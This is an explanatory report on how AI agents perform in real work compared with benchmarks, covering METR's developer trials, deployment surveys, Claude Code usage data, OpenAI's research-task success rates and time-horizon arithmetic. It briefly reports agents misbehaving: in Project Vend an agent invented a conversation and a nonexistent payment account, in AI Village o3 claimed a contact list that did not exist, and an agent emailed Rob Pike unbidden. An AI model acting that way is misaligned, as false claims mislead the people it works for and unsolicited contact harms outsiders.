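Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, yet developers who mostly used it and its predecessor became slower on tasks that took about two hours on average. This may be because METR measures task length by timing people who are new to the code. On METR's own problems, such people took at least five times as long as maintainers. A task that takes a maintainer one hour might therefore count as five hours or more in METR's suite, far beyond the agent's horizon.

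The August results suggest that this is not the main reason. The tasks took maintainers 78 minutes on average, so at that ratio they would take a newcomer at least six and a half hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's curve predicts a success rate of about 13% on tasks that long, but the agent passed the tests on 38%, with an interval from 19% to 57%. Familiarity probably matters more because it makes the developer fast, which leaves the agent less time to save, so someone new to the project could benefit from the same agent.

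Time spent checking and redoing bad work, which also limited the savings on GDPval, can make a developer slower with an agent than without one. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes alone, and the developer first spends 15 minutes asking an agent, waiting and checking, then does the task alone if the result is unusable. The task takes 45 minutes on average when half the results are usable, but 69 minutes, or 15% longer than without the agent, when only one in ten is. An agent with a one-hour horizon, as measured by automatic tests, could still produce usable code only one time in ten on a mature project, where reviewers also expect documentation, tests of the new code and a consistent style.

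Developers can lose less time to failures by stopping early, repairing a flawed patch or giving the agent only tasks that suit it, though they have to know which tasks those are. In METR's suite, the agent gets every task whether it suits the agent or not, and a failure wastes nobody's time. In the trial, developers chose when to use AI, and their forecasts suggest they expected too much from it.

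### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025. By then, agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become common among open-source programmers. The trial included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects.

The results METR (2026) published in February pointed to a speedup. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and the returning developers' interval slightly overlaps the one from the first trial, so the results alone don't prove that AI had gone from slowing these developers down to speeding them up.

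METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that benefited most. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks he expected to take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

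Leaving out even a few such tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose AI makes no difference to nine of ten tasks but cuts the other from 20 hours to two. On the logarithmic scale that METR used in the first trial, AI reduces the average time by 21%. If the developer never submits that task, the measured effect is zero. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to give up AI. METR considers their higher expectations the main cause, however.

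Working with several agents at once also made time harder to measure. If a developer spends an hour supervising two agents on two tasks and reports an hour for each, the trial records two hours of work instead of one. Some developers said it was hard to report their time because they did something else while an agent worked. Others were less likely to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them.

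METR concluded that AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the data suggest "material acceleration". The more cautious wording fits the intervals better, though the missing tasks and developers are good reason to suspect the estimates are too low.

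METR could try to repair the trial by giving developers a fixed set of tasks, so that they couldn't hold any back, but they would no longer be doing work they had chosen. It could instead assign each developer at random to use AI for every task or for none. That would also reduce how often developers hold tasks back, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the trial would need more developers to detect the same effect. METR is also considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and has started looking at records of how developers use agents in their ordinary work.

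## Records of agents in use and surveys of those who deploy them

Records of ordinary use don't require anyone to give up AI, a requirement that hampered METR's second trial. But they have no comparison group working without AI, and people choose which tasks to give it. In 2025, most deployed agents worked in short stretches with a person close by.

### What companies deployed in 2025

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that had deployed an agent to real users, and a survey of 306 people who build agents. The main results cover only the 86 respondents who had a system in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so many of the figures are based on fewer than 86 answers.

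Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said ten or fewer and 47% said fewer than five. METR's longer tasks take 10 to 50 actions, so a typical deployed agent would probably return control to a person before finishing one, though respondents may not all have counted steps the way METR counts actions.

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams deliberately limited their agents by fixing the order of the work in advance. One agent prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is necessary, and identifies risks, always in that order. Another investigates faults in live software, but it can only read the systems and write a report for an engineer. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sealed test environment.

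Human review was also the most common way to check agents' work. Of the 31 respondents who described their methods, 74% used human reviewers, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Many used more than one method. With so few answers, the true share using human reviewers could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. Every interviewed team that used a model judge also used human reviewers. In some of these teams, the judge rated its confidence in each result, and experts checked the low-confidence results and a random sample of the rest.

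Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark. They compared versions of their agents on live users or asked for feedback, partly because few jobs have an equivalent of the tests used to check software. The team behind the insurance agent may not learn of a mistake until it costs money or delays a patient's approval.

Some teams kept using old models because newer ones broke the prompts and checks they had tailored to the old ones. When a new model has a longer time horizon on METR's chart, these teams therefore don't benefit from it on the day the model is released.

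Pan and colleagues recruited participants largely through Berkeley events and their own professional networks, and they warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They also studied only projects that reached real users, so the survey can't show how many companies tried an agent and abandoned it.

### How long Claude Code works alone

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, records when it starts work and when it stops, whether because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted by the user. Anthropic can therefore measure how long the agent works without relying on people's memories. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) calls each stretch of work a turn. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

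The 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same. Someone who gives the agent 50 instructions a day would expect one turn that long every 20 days, so this widely quoted increase describes a very small part of its use.

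Clock time is also a poor measure of what an agent can do. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. A 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating output would take 18 minutes in fast mode, which would make the agent look less autonomous. Spending half an hour on a wrong idea would lengthen a turn and make the agent look more autonomous, while stopping to ask a necessary question instead of guessing would shorten it.

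Anthropic compares its 99.9th-percentile turn length, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, and argues that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. But METR's estimate measures how long tasks take people. Agents usually work several times faster, and five hours is about seven times 42 minutes, so an agent could well do five hours of human work in a 42-minute turn. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that it does not try to reason across the two measures. The longest turns also lengthened steadily, without jumps when new models came out, which is better evidence for its argument. This suggests that users let existing models do more as they learned to trust them, though the product was also improving.

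By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but they may also have been giving the agent harder work.

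Users sometimes interrupt an agent that isn't failing. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Claude also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A question is useful only if it comes at the right moment, and the data do not show whether these did.

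Anthropic's figures on success are more limited. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, and average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude classified the tasks and judged the results. The doubling could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%.

Beyond Claude Code, Anthropic sampled almost a million tool calls that customers' agents made through its API. Nearly half were for software engineering. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. The 73% is an upper limit, because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Because Anthropic sampled individual calls, an agent that edits files 200 times counts 200 times as much as one that sends a single email.

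Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and put average use at 20 hours a week. That much use is strong evidence that people value the tool but weaker evidence that it saves them time, because most of the developers in METR's first trial also kept using an editor that had apparently slowed them down.

### A real shop and a group of agents

Usage records rarely cover weeks of work by one agent on a single goal, but two public trials in 2025 did. In one, called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month that spring. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat, while people did the physical work.

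The shop lost money. The agent turned down $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Customers talked it into discounts, and when one pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees who got a discount, it announced a plan to stop but offered discounts again within days. For a while it told people to pay into an account that did not exist. Around 1 April it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

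By December 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5 running the shop, Anthropic reported that the shop was mostly making money. The agent also had better tools for tracking customers and costs, and it now had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic gave these procedures much of the credit, which fits what Pan and colleagues heard from companies. The agent still agreed to requests too readily. For example, it was ready to agree a price for onions to be delivered months later, until someone mentioned that American law bans trading in onion futures.

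The AI Village, run by the nonprofit Sage, gives agents from competing companies their own computers and a shared chat. Four agents began in April 2025 with the goal of raising money for charity, and collected about $2,000 in a month, probably in part from people who were following the experiment. When they next tried to organize an event, OpenAI's o3 claimed to have a long list of contacts, and the group wasted hours on the list, which did not exist. The other agents treated o3's false claim as fact, much as an early error persisted in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined.

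Newer models were better at operating their computers, so their bad ideas also reached more people. At Christmas 2025, the agents had instructions to perform acts of kindness, and one running on Claude Opus 4.5 sent the programmer Rob Pike an unsolicited thank-you email, which made him furious. This would have counted as a success on many tests, because the agent found an address, wrote a message and sent it.

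Neither trial produced a success rate. Each followed a few agents whose tools changed and who dealt with people who sometimes helped or teased them. The trials are most useful for showing failures that take days to develop, such as a discount policy that returns after the agent has agreed to end it.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI has published much more systematic data on real work, but the data cover agents from 2026 and only its own research organization. It uses an AI classifier to review researchers' sessions with coding agents. In the September 2026 version, OpenAI used the classifier to look for evidence of whether each task had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, without timing anyone on them.

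The September success rates included tasks in which a researcher had helped. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. The November report counts only success without intervention and uses an updated method, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so its rates can't be read as a continuation of September's. By this measure, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March.

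In September, OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If a classifier could determine the outcome of only 60 of 100 tasks, and 28 of those were successes, the reported success rate would be 47%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 28% to 68%. If the November method also leaves out such tasks, the uncertainty in its success rate depends heavily on how many there are.

The rates for August to October vary widely by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others.

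| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

Agents did well at monitoring and explaining, but worse at building things that have to work. This may be partly because the tasks define success differently. If nothing goes wrong during a training run, an agent monitoring it succeeds by raising no alarm, much as an agent that does nothing passes the τ-bench tasks where the request is impossible. Code that runs trained models, however, has to work with a large existing system.

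The spread also makes the rise from 23% to 46% harder to interpret. Suppose an agent's success rates stay fixed at 79% for monitoring tasks and 25% for coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of its work and the rest is coding, its overall success rate climbs from 30% to 47%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. In September it reported that agents were used mainly to write research and infrastructure code in January, and that monitoring and technical help then grew notably. Those two uses have the highest success rates. But OpenAI also reported that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which should have lowered the rates. The agents almost certainly improved, but the figures don't show by how much.

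OpenAI's records also show that running time is a poor measure of output. In October, agents worked about 46 hours per researcher per day, the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days, because researchers ran several at once. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) notes that this measures activity rather than quality. The median researcher's daily use rose 62% in a month to $2,400 at list prices, but EconoTimes reports that a switch to more expensive models could account for some of the increase.

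According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months rather than lose the agents. That choice was hypothetical, however, and the researchers also complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgment.

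OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's statement that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 measure different things. OpenAI's figure is the success rate among tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so a company could have a high rate and still delegate very little. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic's index weights tasks by human working time, and Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under supervision.

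### Sixteen minutes or two hours

The same data can make agents look much weaker. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He compares these figures with 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. In METR's sample, the horizon doubles with about every five points on the index. The extrapolated horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

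These benchmark horizons are extrapolated, but the gap exists even without the extrapolation. Naam puts METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview at four hours, 15 times his figure for OpenAI, even though Mythos Preview is months older than the agents OpenAI's researchers were using in October.

A short 80% horizon is also compatible with OpenAI's much more impressive 46%. METR's logistic curve can pass through both points, 80% at 16 minutes and 46% at three hours, the middle of the two-to-four-hour range. The natural logarithm of the odds is 1.39 at 80% and −0.16 at 46%. Three hours is 3.49 doublings of 16 minutes, so the slope is

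b = (1.39 + 0.16) / 3.49 ≈ 0.44

This curve is shallow, with a slope close to the 0.41 calculated for Claude Opus 4.5 from METR's 2025 figures. It crosses 50% at about two hours and 20 minutes. It also predicts 35% success on six-hour tasks, the same rate OpenAI reports for tasks of four to eight hours, though that figure was not used to fit the curve. A report that agents manage 16 minutes and a report that they complete almost half of three-hour tasks can therefore describe the same agents.

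However, the two points are not quite comparable, because the 46% is OpenAI's raw estimate, while Naam raised the 80% horizon to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The raw 80% horizon must be shorter, so a curve through two raw points would be even shallower. Adjusting both points would instead lengthen the 50% horizon. If a similar allowance raised 46% to 55%, for example, the curve would cross 50% at about four and a half hours.

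Naam's adjustment favors the agents, so it doesn't exaggerate the gap. The human times are the weaker part of his comparison. METR's contractors needed five to 18 times as long as maintainers, and Naam accepts that the difference between generalists and experts could be as much as tenfold. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, a 16-minute task could take one of METR's contractors between 80 minutes and almost five hours, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to roughly two- to sevenfold. If the estimates are for a generally skilled programmer, no such correction applies. A model's estimate from a session record may not correspond clearly to either.

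Errors in the success labels also affect the estimates, especially the 80% horizon. Suppose the classifier wrongly fails 10% of successes and wrongly passes 10% of failures. A measured success rate of 80% then corresponds to a true rate of 87.5%, and a measured 46% to a true 45%. Correcting for this gives the curve a slope of 0.61 and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, nearly double the original, but moves the 50% horizon by only a few minutes. The two real error rates may not be equal. The models used to judge browser agents passed many runs that people considered failures, and a classifier that did the same would make OpenAI's agents look better than they are.

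Small differences between short horizons may mean little. Fithian found that success rates were flat across tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes. If the same is true of work inside AI companies, a slight change in success rates could move an 80% horizon from nine minutes to 30, and Google's shorter figure would not show that its agents are much worse than OpenAI's.

The choice of tasks can make agents look either worse or better in use than on benchmarks. Benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, where, as Lee points out, goals can change as a project develops and people may disagree about whether a job is finished. This is Naam's main explanation for the gap, and it is a good one. A researcher who plans to steer the agent also has little reason to write complete instructions. If the researcher then changes the requirements halfway through, the task may no longer count as completed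 without intervention, even though the agent made no mistake. But researchers also don't delegate work that they expect an agent to spoil, so the success rate on everything they do would probably be lower than the rate on what they delegate.

The gap is easier to explain at 50% success. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that is a 50% horizon, it is 13 to 17 times the two hours and 20 minutes implied by OpenAI's data. That falls within the five-to-18-fold range between contractors and maintainers, so unfamiliarity with the code could account for the whole difference at 50%, but for only part of the 33-fold difference at 80%. OpenAI could test this by timing its researchers on a random sample of the delegated tasks.
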